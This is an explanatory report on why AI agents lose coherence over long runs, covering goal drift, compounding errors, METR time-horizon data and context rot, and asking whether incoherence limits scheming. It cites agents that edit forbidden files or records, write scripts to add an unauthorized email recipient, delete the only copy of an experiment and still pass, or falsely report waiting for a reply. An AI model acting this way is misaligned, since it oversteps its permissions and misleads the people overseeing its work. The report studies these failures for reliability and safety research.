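# Loss of coherence in long AI agent runs, and whether it limits extended plans

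## What does it mean for an agent to lose coherence, and why might that limit its plans?

An AI agent loses coherence when, during a long task, it stops pursuing the goal it was given or loses track of the state of the work. It may break a rule it had followed for hours, drift into a different project, repeat a failed step dozens of times, or build on an early error. Engineers study the problem because they want agents that can finish long jobs. Safety researchers also study it because an agent that cannot stay on course for long may be unable to carry out a long, harmful plan. Coherence here refers to one agent's behavior over time, not to whether different copies of a model share the same goals.

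### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of words. The model can only write, so it needs software to turn its writing into action. This software is called the scaffold, or, by many engineers, the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that connects the model and scaffold in OpenAI's coding agent, and *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) reports that most agents share the same loop.

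The scaffold builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. In Codex, the model keeps no record between these passes, so its only information about the agent's past is in the text the scaffold sends it.

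The text an agent works from grows with every step. A model's context window is the most tokens it can take into account at one time, including both the prompt and the reply. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, says that a 24-hour run will not fit in any window now on developers' roadmaps, and that performance falls well before the window is full. Scaffolds therefore compact the accumulated text into a shorter summary, and the agent continues from that. The agent can also keep notes in files outside the context and read them again later.

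A run is one agent's continuous work on one task, and an instance is the single running copy of the model that does the work. Here, a run and its instance both continue through any number of compactions. This usage is consistent with Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, which presents compaction as a way for a model to maintain continuity on long tasks.

One could also count each fresh context as a new instance. Osmani quotes Anthropic's comparison to engineers who work on a project in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, gives a practical reason to count this way, at least where permissions are at stake. Zava cites an internal OpenAI report about an agent that, after a context reset, took up an unrelated and malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to a message, though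 it never ran them. There is no single correct place to draw the line, since according to *The Artificial Self*, the instance, the model and the persona are all coherent boundaries for an AI's identity. But the choice matters, because if every fresh context is a new instance, then by definition no single instance can do a job longer than one context window.

### Four failures in one run

Suppose a company has a twenty-year-old invoicing program written in a language that nobody on its staff reads. It asks an agent to rebuild the program in a modern language so that the new version prints exactly the same invoices, and tells it to leave the folder of live customer records alone. The job takes two days and several compactions.

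On the second morning the agent needs a test invoice with an unusual discount. It finds a customer record that nearly fits and edits it, forgetting an instruction. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The instruction may still be in the context but have no effect on what the model does. In one of the paper's examples, a user says never to touch the payments schema of a database, and the agent later proposes dropping an index on the payments tables as part of a clean-up. Alternatively, the text may be gone because the scaffold cut it or the summary left it out. The two failures look identical from outside but need different repairs. A bigger context window would help with lost text but might do nothing for text that the model overlooks.

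The agent has also noticed that the old program rounds tax in a peculiar way. It first copies the quirk, then adds an option to correct the rounding, and later makes the correction the default. By the second evening it is redesigning the page layout, and it reports that it has built a better invoicing program, although the company asked for the same one. This is goal drift, which *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. The paper gives the example of a coding agent that at first respects limits on which files it may change and gradually extends its work into forbidden directories. Drift is close to forgetting, but it changes the aim itself rather than only dropping a constraint, often by steps that each look sensible. Osmani describes one way drift can happen, in which the scaffold summarizes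 the goal and then summarizes the summary, losing some of the meaning each time.

A derailment is a breakdown in which an agent loops or pursues something irrelevant and seldom recovers. For example, an agent might spend three hours repeating the same install command, with small variations, for a library that a test needs but the machine cannot download. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Evidence of the mix-up had appeared in what it read, but it never checked. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models manage a simulated vending business, every model had some runs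 that derailed.

The last failure starts in the third hour. The agent reads "04/05" in the company's data as May 4, when the old program meant April 5. It uses that reading in the code for due dates, then in the code for late fees, then in its own tests, which pass because they contain the same mistake. The sample invoices still match because the program prints each date unchanged. Only the late fees come out wrong. In a comparable database example from Wang, Bai and colleagues, an early table omits a filter for deleted records, which inflates the numbers in every later analysis.

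*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labels individual steps in agent runs as correct or incorrect. In software work, the step after a correct one was wrong 3.0% of the time, and the step after a wrong one was wrong 40.4% of the time. Some of that gap must come from hard tasks, which produce strings of wrong steps whether or not one causes the next. But when AI judges sorted the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones, the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, as one would expect if agents build on their errors.

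### Coherence of goal and coherence of execution

An agent has goal coherence if its behaviour still serves the task it received. It has execution coherence if it tracks its work (what it has finished, what failed, which facts it has checked) well enough to choose a sensible next step. Drift is a loss of goal coherence, while looping and building on a mistake are losses of execution coherence. Forgetting an instruction has elements of both, because the instruction is part of what the user asked for, but the cause is usually a lapse of memory or attention.

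An agent can lose either one without losing the other. The agent that repeats the install command for three hours is still trying to rebuild the invoicing program, and the agent that redesigns the invoices may be well organised, with every test passing. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, also distinguishes goal drift from a decline in accuracy.

Studying execution and studying goals also require different evidence. To study execution, researchers can lengthen a task and count successes, or read through failed runs and mark where they went wrong. Neither method reveals much about goals, because a failed run may be due to incompetence and a successful one can hide a breach. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and still passed. To see whether an agent's goal has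 changed, an experimenter needs a situation in which two goals call for different actions. Arike and colleagues built one by having agents manage a share portfolio under orders either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, in a simulated market where an investment could serve only one of the two. The agent's trades then show which goal it is pursuing, whatever it says about itself.

Even there, goal drift can be hard to distinguish from poor execution. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same market and had newer models take over from a weaker one that had already strayed from its goal. Several of them put each quarter's new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift, because the instructions expressly required the agent to use its whole budget. A reader could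 as easily call it poor execution of a goal the model had correctly identified. The distinction matters for safety because better bookkeeping would fix poor execution but might not fix goal drift.

### The argument in premises

Menon and colleagues express the reassuring view in passing: risks from deception are "currently mitigated by agents' inability to steadfastly pursue goals over long contexts". Arike and colleagues make the same connection from the other side. Scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that nobody assigned, becomes substantially riskier once a model can follow a deceptive goal coherently over a long time. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

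1. A large plan needs a long run.
2. An agent's coherence falls as its run lengthens.
3. Nothing inside the run or outside it can repair the fall.
4. So one instance cannot complete a large plan.

Premise 1 is about tasks, so measurements of how much work agents finish in runs of different lengths bear on it. To use them, we first need to decide how to measure length. Prakash describes an agent that reorders stock for a manufacturer. It gathers quotes, then waits two days for a manager's approval and three weeks for the goods, so the job lasts most of a month but takes few steps. Vending-Bench runs can pass 20 million tokens. The argument depends on whichever kind of length reduces coherence, which is more likely to be tokens and dependent steps than elapsed time.

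Human working time is also a poor guide to how long an agent's run will be. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with the evaluation group METR, sets a task much like the invoicing job: rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, which Epoch AI thinks would take an unaided engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. So a plan that is large by human standards may need only a fairly short run. (The time horizon, a common measure, is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which an agent succeeds half the time, so it is also a poor guide to the length of the run.) Other plans do take long runs. A model worked on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks for 19 days without human intervention.

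The obvious evidence for premise 2, the claim that coherence falls with length, is success rates on tasks of increasing length. Wang, Bai and colleagues chained subtasks together in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. In all four, success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply, though at different points. The two models they tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, are well behind the current ones. Lower success on longer tasks also doesn't show that an agent gets worse during a run. A typist who spoils one page in a hundred will produce fewer flawless long books than flawless short ones, even if their accuracy never changes. To support premise 2, an experiment has to show that an agent does worse late in a run than early in it, on work of the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) comes closer,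 reporting that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, but it gives no figures.

Testing premise 3, that nothing can repair the fall, requires evidence about recovery and remedies. Agents recover badly without outside help. Rahman and colleagues found that 69.5% of runs with a mistake never solved the task, and that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own errors about one time in seven. Agents recover better with outside feedback. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. Agents operating a computer through a terminal, where the feedback is poorer, usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of tasks.

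Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the study covered only failures, it doesn't show how often agents recover, but it does suggest that a better checker could often find the evidence needed to correct an error. When OpenAI trained its model to remember instructions, the model stayed aligned through longer runs. Premise 3 says that repair is impossible, which is hard to establish. The failure of today's remedies supports it only weakly, and a single remedy that works at a given length would refute it for runs of that length.

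The three premises don't establish the conclusion on their own. Coherence could fall irreparably as a run gets longer and still be good enough to finish the job. The argument also requires that coherence fall below what the plan needs before the plan is complete, and plans differ in how much they need. A software project with thorough tests can succeed despite many mistakes, while a plan that depends on an irreversible step, or on nobody noticing, may fail after very few. The 14-hour rebuild passed 2,000 of its 2,001 tests, so anyone who claims that one instance cannot complete a large plan now has to specify how large the plan is and how much room for error it has.

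## Does the chance of failure compound as tasks get longer?

In the simplest model, an agent has the same small chance e of going wrong at every step, and one wrong step ruins the task. The agent then gets through n steps with probability (1 − e)^n. At 99% accuracy per step, it finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. To have an even chance of finishing a 10,000-step task, it needs an error rate of about 0.007%, or roughly one error in every 14,000 steps.

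*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps an agent can manage at a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A test of single steps would barely distinguish the last two agents, though one can do tasks ten times as long as the other. Judging agents by their accuracy on short questions will therefore underrate how fast the length of the tasks they can do is growing.

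### LeCun's argument and the reply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used the formula to argue against language models at a New York University debate in March 2023, in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and takes what it has already written as given. If each token has some chance e of leading the answer away from anything correct, the chance of a good answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Lowering e slows the decline, but it remains exponential.

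The argument assumes that every step has the same independent chance of error and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues also adopt these assumptions for illustration, then drop them. The second assumption is plainly too strong. People often make mistakes in long pieces of work and still finish them, because they reread.

Suppose an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm. Its effective error rate falls from e to e(1 − r), so it can work 1/(1 − r) times as long with the same chance of success. Repairing nine errors in ten lets it work ten times as long. Repairing one in seven, which is about how often Rahman and colleagues found agents catching their own errors when nothing was visibly broken, adds only 17%. Repair at a fixed rate therefore leaves LeCun's exponential in place, but long runs are no longer doomed, because the length an agent can manage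 depends on e and r, and builders can improve both through better training or by adding checks and votes.

Whether the chance of error really is the same at every step is something only data can settle.

### What METR measures

The best-known data on success and task length come from METR, the nonprofit evaluation group that helped build the program-rebuilding benchmark described earlier. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) looks at length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills that single steps require, which fits the idea that the chance of failure compounds.

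METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a smooth curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

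In METR's first data, from 2019 to early 2025, the best horizon doubled about every seven months. After METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, it found faster growth among recent models, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. On the new suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour, GPT-5 about three and a half, and Claude Opus 4.5 a little over five. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

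The intervals are that wide because there are few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31; the rest are estimates. METR calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable. The growth rate is much more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. The horizons could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people.

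Mythos Preview was the last point on METR's original plot. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November and also raises the measurement problem. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It also says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on work that calls for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

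Time horizons are also much longer on METR's tasks than on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a general index of capability, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but errors in that inference are unlikely to explain such a large gap. METR expects a gap because its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which isn't true of most jobs.

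### From a half-life to a falling hazard

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation using the hazard rate, a concept from survival analysis. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far. Ord found that a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two.

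In Ord's model, an agent's METR time horizon is its half-life, the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%. The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't be expected to do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has a 25% chance of getting through both.

If an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, the task length it completes 80% of the time should be about 0.32 of the length it completes 50% of the time. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought close enough given the noise.

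People fit the constant-hazard model much less well. The professionals in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the model predicts a success rate of 0.4%, not the 6.25% that Ord gives. The professionals' actual rate was more than fifty times higher than that prediction.

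In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds a second number, k, to let the hazard change with length. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

where T50 is the time horizon. Whatever the value of k, the formula gives 50% at t = T50. With k = 1 it reduces to Ord's half-life. With k above 1 the hazard grows as the task goes on, as it does for an ageing machine, and with k below 1 it shrinks. Every AI model in the data came out below 1, most of them near 0.6, and people came out at about 0.37. At k = 0.6 each doubling of a task's length lowers the hazard by about a quarter.

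That changed Ord's mind within weeks. Adding a parameter always improves a statistical model's fit, so the better fit alone would have meant little. But in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord found it convincing that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. The difference matters a good deal far from the 50% point, so the table gives the chance of success on tasks much shorter and much longer than the horizon.

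| Curve | A tenth of the horizon | Ten times the horizon | A hundred times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 93% | 0.1% | effectively zero |
| Weibull, typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | 84% | 6% | 0.002% |
| Weibull, people (k = 0.37) | 74% | 20% | 2% |
| METR's log-logistic curve | 91% | 9% | 1% |

The last row uses METR's fitted curve, the log-logistic, in which the odds of success (successes per failure) drop by a fixed factor each time task length doubles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons imply that the odds roughly halve with each doubling. The log-logistic fits the data slightly better than the Weibull in Hamilton's comparison. The two curves are nearly the same around the 50% point, where most of the data lie, and differ more at the ends.

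The models differ most clearly at high reliability. At k = 0.6, an agent with a twelve-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 37 seconds, compared with ten minutes under a constant hazard. Ord reports that the 99% horizon under the Weibull is a twentieth of that under the log-logistic. He mildly prefers the Weibull because he finds its shape more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

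The Weibull parameter k hardly changed between model generations. The improvement came from the other parameter, which lowers the hazard by the same proportion at every task length. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was ordinary for a model with such a long 50% horizon, and Ord had expected its k to be closer to the human one as a result. Instead, its overall hazard matched people's, and its k was similar to other models'.

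A commenter under the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reads the trend differently, saying that on METR's logistic curve the slope for AI had basically caught up with the human one by Claude 4.5, although the trend is noisy. Such disagreement is to be expected when the estimates are this loose. For example, putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 15 and 59 minutes into the Weibull formula gives a k of about 0.8, which implies a 1.3% chance of success on a task ten times the horizon, well below 6%.

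### Is the hazard falling inside a run?

METR's data can't support the conclusion that premise 2 of the argument, that coherence falls with length, is wrong. These results may suggest that conclusion because, if the hazard falls as a task goes on, an agent that has survived the first hours looks safer in the next ones.

The horizontal axis is human working time, which is a poor guide to the length of a run, as the MirrorCode rebuilds showed. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. So Ord's hazard "per hour" is a rate per hour of human working time, rather than per hour that the agent runs.

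Each point on the curve is a separate task that an agent either solved or did not, so the curve also does not follow any run through time. If an agent fails an eight-hour task, METR's data record that it failed but not when it went wrong. In this analysis, "surviving" to the fourth hour means solving a different task that takes a person four hours.

METR describes its typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would instead count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Longer tasks in METR's suite therefore also tend to be harder, so a drop in success could come from either length or difficulty.

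Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficulty for AI relates to human time across the 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely rises for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and it rises steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A smooth curve with a single k misses the flat stretch.

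The strongest evidence against compounding as the main explanation comes from METR's answer to a reader's question. On tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate in that range was around one half. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts would all succeed on one task in 64 and all fail on another one in 64, so only about 3% of tasks would have uniform results, compared with the two-thirds observed. Most of GPT-5's failures in this range depended on which task it faced, a pattern that random slips along a long chain of steps would not produce.

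Tasks that differ this much can also make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Ord raised the possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Suppose half the tasks in a suite have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent fails on 28% of tasks in the first hour. By the end of the tenth hour it has failed on nearly all the harder tasks, so almost all the remaining tasks are easy ones, and it fails on only 7% of them in the eleventh hour. The hazard for the whole suite has dropped by three-quarters, even though the hazard for each task has stayed constant. Survival analysts call this hidden variation between tasks frailty.

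The same effect could account for some of the gap between people and machines. METR fits a separate curve for each AI model, but its human curve pools people of different ability. Ord points out that even if each person had a constant hazard, the pooled curve would decline more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, so the low human k of 0.37 may partly reflect who took the tests. Ord also suggests that it may reflect people being better at going back to repair a failed subtask. METR's data don't separate the two explanations, and a suite that mixes easy and hard tasks could hide a hazard that rises during every run.

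### Experiments that count steps

To see what happens inside a run, researchers need a task whose steps are all equally difficult and each have a correct answer. Sinha and colleagues built one in which the model sees a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a list of common five-letter words. On each turn, the model gets a word and must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond what the model is given.

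The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and almost all of them got the first turn right nearly every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy per turn was falling as the run went on, which is direct evidence for premise 2 that METR's curves can't provide.

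Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then tested it at turn 100. With an error-free record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect under the same conditions. But the more errors the record contained, the worse all of these models did next, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Their likely explanation is that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

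This result strengthens the finding by Rahman and colleagues that wrong steps tend to follow wrong steps. Hard tasks could partly explain that pattern, but here the task never got harder and the experimenters inserted the errors themselves, so the inserted errors must have caused the later ones.

The effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with thinking mode on were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to aim for the right answer rather than to continue the text, as ordinary training does. Or the models may reason from scratch each turn, since their reasoning never referred to their earlier answers. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. So the chance of failure can rise during a run,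 but in this task it did so only in models that answered without thinking, and agents now run on thinking models.

In a second test, the models had to add up a long list of words in one turn. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its error rate was constant and it corrected none of its mistakes, GPT-5 was making about one mistake in 10,000 steps in 2025, close to the rate needed for a 50% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake. But the test makes models look more reliable than they would be on a real chain of dependent steps, because a model can add up parts of the list in any order and then combine the totals.

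In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, compute the MD5 digest of a text, a short fingerprint made by scrambling four numbers through 64 rounds. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order, 196 times, and carry the four numbers correctly from each call to the next. A single wrong digit at any step makes the digest wrong, so the model can't reach the correct answer by guessing.

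Of the 34 runs on one provider's servers that produced a digest, 21 (62%) were right. Another 71 runs on the same servers produced none, but some of those were development runs that Pai and Xian abandoned. The true success rate therefore lies between 62% and 20%, the rate if every run is counted. Those figures correspond to an error rate per call of roughly 0.25% to 0.8%. Either error rate is respectable for a small model, since an agent that got 99% of its calls right would finish only 14% of the time.

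Keeping the model's own reasoning in its context between calls made the largest difference. When the scaffold removed that reasoning, runs collapsed within the first 12 to 24 calls, and putting the same words back in the model's visible replies did not help. This is slightly at odds with the adding experiment, in which thinking models managed without their earlier reasoning. Those models could read the running total in their last answer, whereas the MD5 model had to remember which of four numbers went where after every round. The two models also learned to reason in different formats.

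Nearly half of the MD5 runs that gave no digest stopped within the first 24 calls, an eighth of the way through the chain. Across all the runs, the chance of failure per call starts high and then drops. The drop probably reflects the mix of runs, which come from several of the provider's server set-ups and include abandoned tests, and mixing can have the same effect in METR's data. On a second provider's servers, the model from the MD5 runs produced no correct digest in 73 runs.

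Other failures came late and always in the same place. In seven of the long runs, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48, skipping all eight rounds in the second half of a 16-round block. None of the successful runs contained that jump. A run that fails this way can look perfect for its first 39 rounds. A formula with one value of e would spread the risk of this failure evenly over all 196 calls.

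## Why does a model work less well as its context fills?

In the adding experiment, length alone made the smaller models less accurate, even when the record had no errors. Engineers call this decline in performance with longer context "context rot", and it often starts well before the window is full. An agent's context grows with every tool call, so context rot is the most obvious reason to believe premise 2, that coherence falls as a run gets longer.

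### How attention divides over a text

A language model chooses each token by drawing on the tokens before it, through a mechanism called attention. It gives every earlier token a score for how well that token matches what the current position needs, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Token j gets the weight

a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

where s_j is its score and n is the number of tokens in the context. The model then mixes information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights.

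Attention weights are never exactly zero, so each token added to the context takes a little weight from the others. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that a standard model cannot selectively exclude an entry. If a token carrying a fact the model needs scores 8 points above every filler token, it gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 filler tokens, 23% among 10,000 and 3% among 100,000.

This loss isn't inevitable. With a gap of 16 points, the same token keeps 99% of the weight among 100,000. Because the scores work through an exponential, the gap has to widen by only 2.3 points each time the text becomes ten times as long. A model that separates relevant from irrelevant text sharply enough would barely notice the filler. (Real models run many copies of this mechanism in dozens of layers, so these figures illustrate the competition and don't predict anyone's accuracy.)

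Passages similar to the right one are much worse than filler, because they also get high attention scores. If each similar token scores 2 points below the right one, the right token keeps 88% of the attention weight when there is one similar token, 42% when there are ten, and 10% when there are 64. An agent's context is full of similar passages, such as earlier drafts of a file and old test results.

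According to Anthropic's engineers, as reported in *Key Challenges in Context Management*, a text of n tokens contains n² pairwise relationships, and the model captures them less well as n grows. They also say that models see fewer very long sequences in training and so have less practice with them. Training on longer text helps only up to a point. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), a model's next-token predictions improved as the training window lengthened, then levelled off or got worse once the window was roughly ten to a hundred times as long as the average test text.

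### Is it the searching or the length?

Early research treated long contexts as a search problem. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) summarizes the two best-known results, both from 2024. "Lost in the Middle" found that models did worse when the critical information was in the middle of the context, and the RULER tests found that most models' effective context was rarely more than half the advertised length. Both results are now mostly out of date. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), frontier models now generally score close to the maximum on RULER.

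Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on increasingly long inputs while keeping the tasks equally hard. Chroma builds retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in short prompts, but it published its code. In its main test, a model had to find one sentence, the "needle", in a long stack of essays or papers. Chroma tried the needle in 11 positions and found no notable difference in accuracy. Accuracy fell faster with length when the wording of the question and the needle was less similar.

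Accuracy also fell when the text included decoys, which were sentences similar to the needle. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, which was to write every week. One decoy gave a college professor's advice, and another a high-school classmate's. Four decoys lowered accuracy more than one did, and the drop grew as the text got longer. Claude models tended to respond that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Surprisingly, all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences so that the text no longer made sense, and Chroma does not claim to know why.

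Chroma also asked models 306 questions about chat histories averaging 113,000 tokens, then asked them again with only the roughly 300 relevant tokens. Every model did much better on the short version, and letting the models think first didn't close the gap. When asked how many days separated two events, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, though it did. The long version also required the models to search for the relevant text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

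Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, removed the need to search for the relevant facts. They put a problem's facts at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The problems were easy, such as adding three of fifty listed numbers or answering multiple-choice questions. To check that a model could find the facts, they asked it to recite them word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so on 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2%.

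Du and colleagues then replaced the filler essays with blank space, which still lowered the accuracy of both small models they tested. Finally, they masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the facts and the question. This differed from the short version only in the distance between the facts and the question, yet Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers still fell from 97% to 47%. Competition for attention can't explain this drop, because the models couldn't attend to the filler. Unfamiliar distances can explain it, and Du and colleagues connect the drop to a bias towards positions that are common in training.

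The larger models of the time did far better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly, and GPT-4o lost no more than 8.5 points on any task. The Claude model fell from 82% to about 15% on the multiple-choice questions, but guessing among four options would score 25%, so it had probably stopped giving answers in the required form. Length alone therefore harms small models much more than large ones. Shortening the text helps. When Mistral 7B first recited the facts and then solved the problem from its recitation alone, its score on school mathematics with 26,000 tokens of filler rose from 36% to 67%. Summarizing an agent's context works on the same principle, but has its own drawbacks.

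### When old values crowd out the new one

Proactive interference is the trouble people have recalling something new because of something similar they learned earlier. Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a version of the test psychologists use for it in *Unable to Forget*. A model read a stream of updates to 46 categories ("visual art: Pollock", later "visual art: Basquiat"), with 3 to 400 updates per category, and was then asked for the latest value of each.

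Accuracy fell in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling of the updates lowered accuracy by about the same amount. At 400 updates the largest models still did fairly well, while nearly all the medium-sized ones scored zero. The wrong answers were mostly old values. At first these came from just before the final update, then from much earlier in the stream, and under the heaviest load the models also invented values. Telling the models to disregard earlier values barely helped.

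To rule out length as the explanation, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when asked about two categories and scored below 5% when asked about all 46. Reporting 46 answers is more work than reporting two, so the test doesn't isolate interference perfectly, but it shows that accuracy can vary greatly at a fixed length. Among 30 open models, model size predicted resistance to interference, but context window length did not. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) adds that in all 39 models tested, old values harmed recall of new ones more than new values harmed recall of old ones. More than 97% of the wrong answers came without any sign of doubt.

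*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of small open models to test whether they lose an updated value or retain it but fail to use it. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on long prompts in which the value never changed. When the value did change, 331 of the model's 333 wrong answers were old values. Guo and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the current value from the model's internal state. On the dialogues that Qwen answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 85%, compared with 3 to 6% when they scrambled its training labels.

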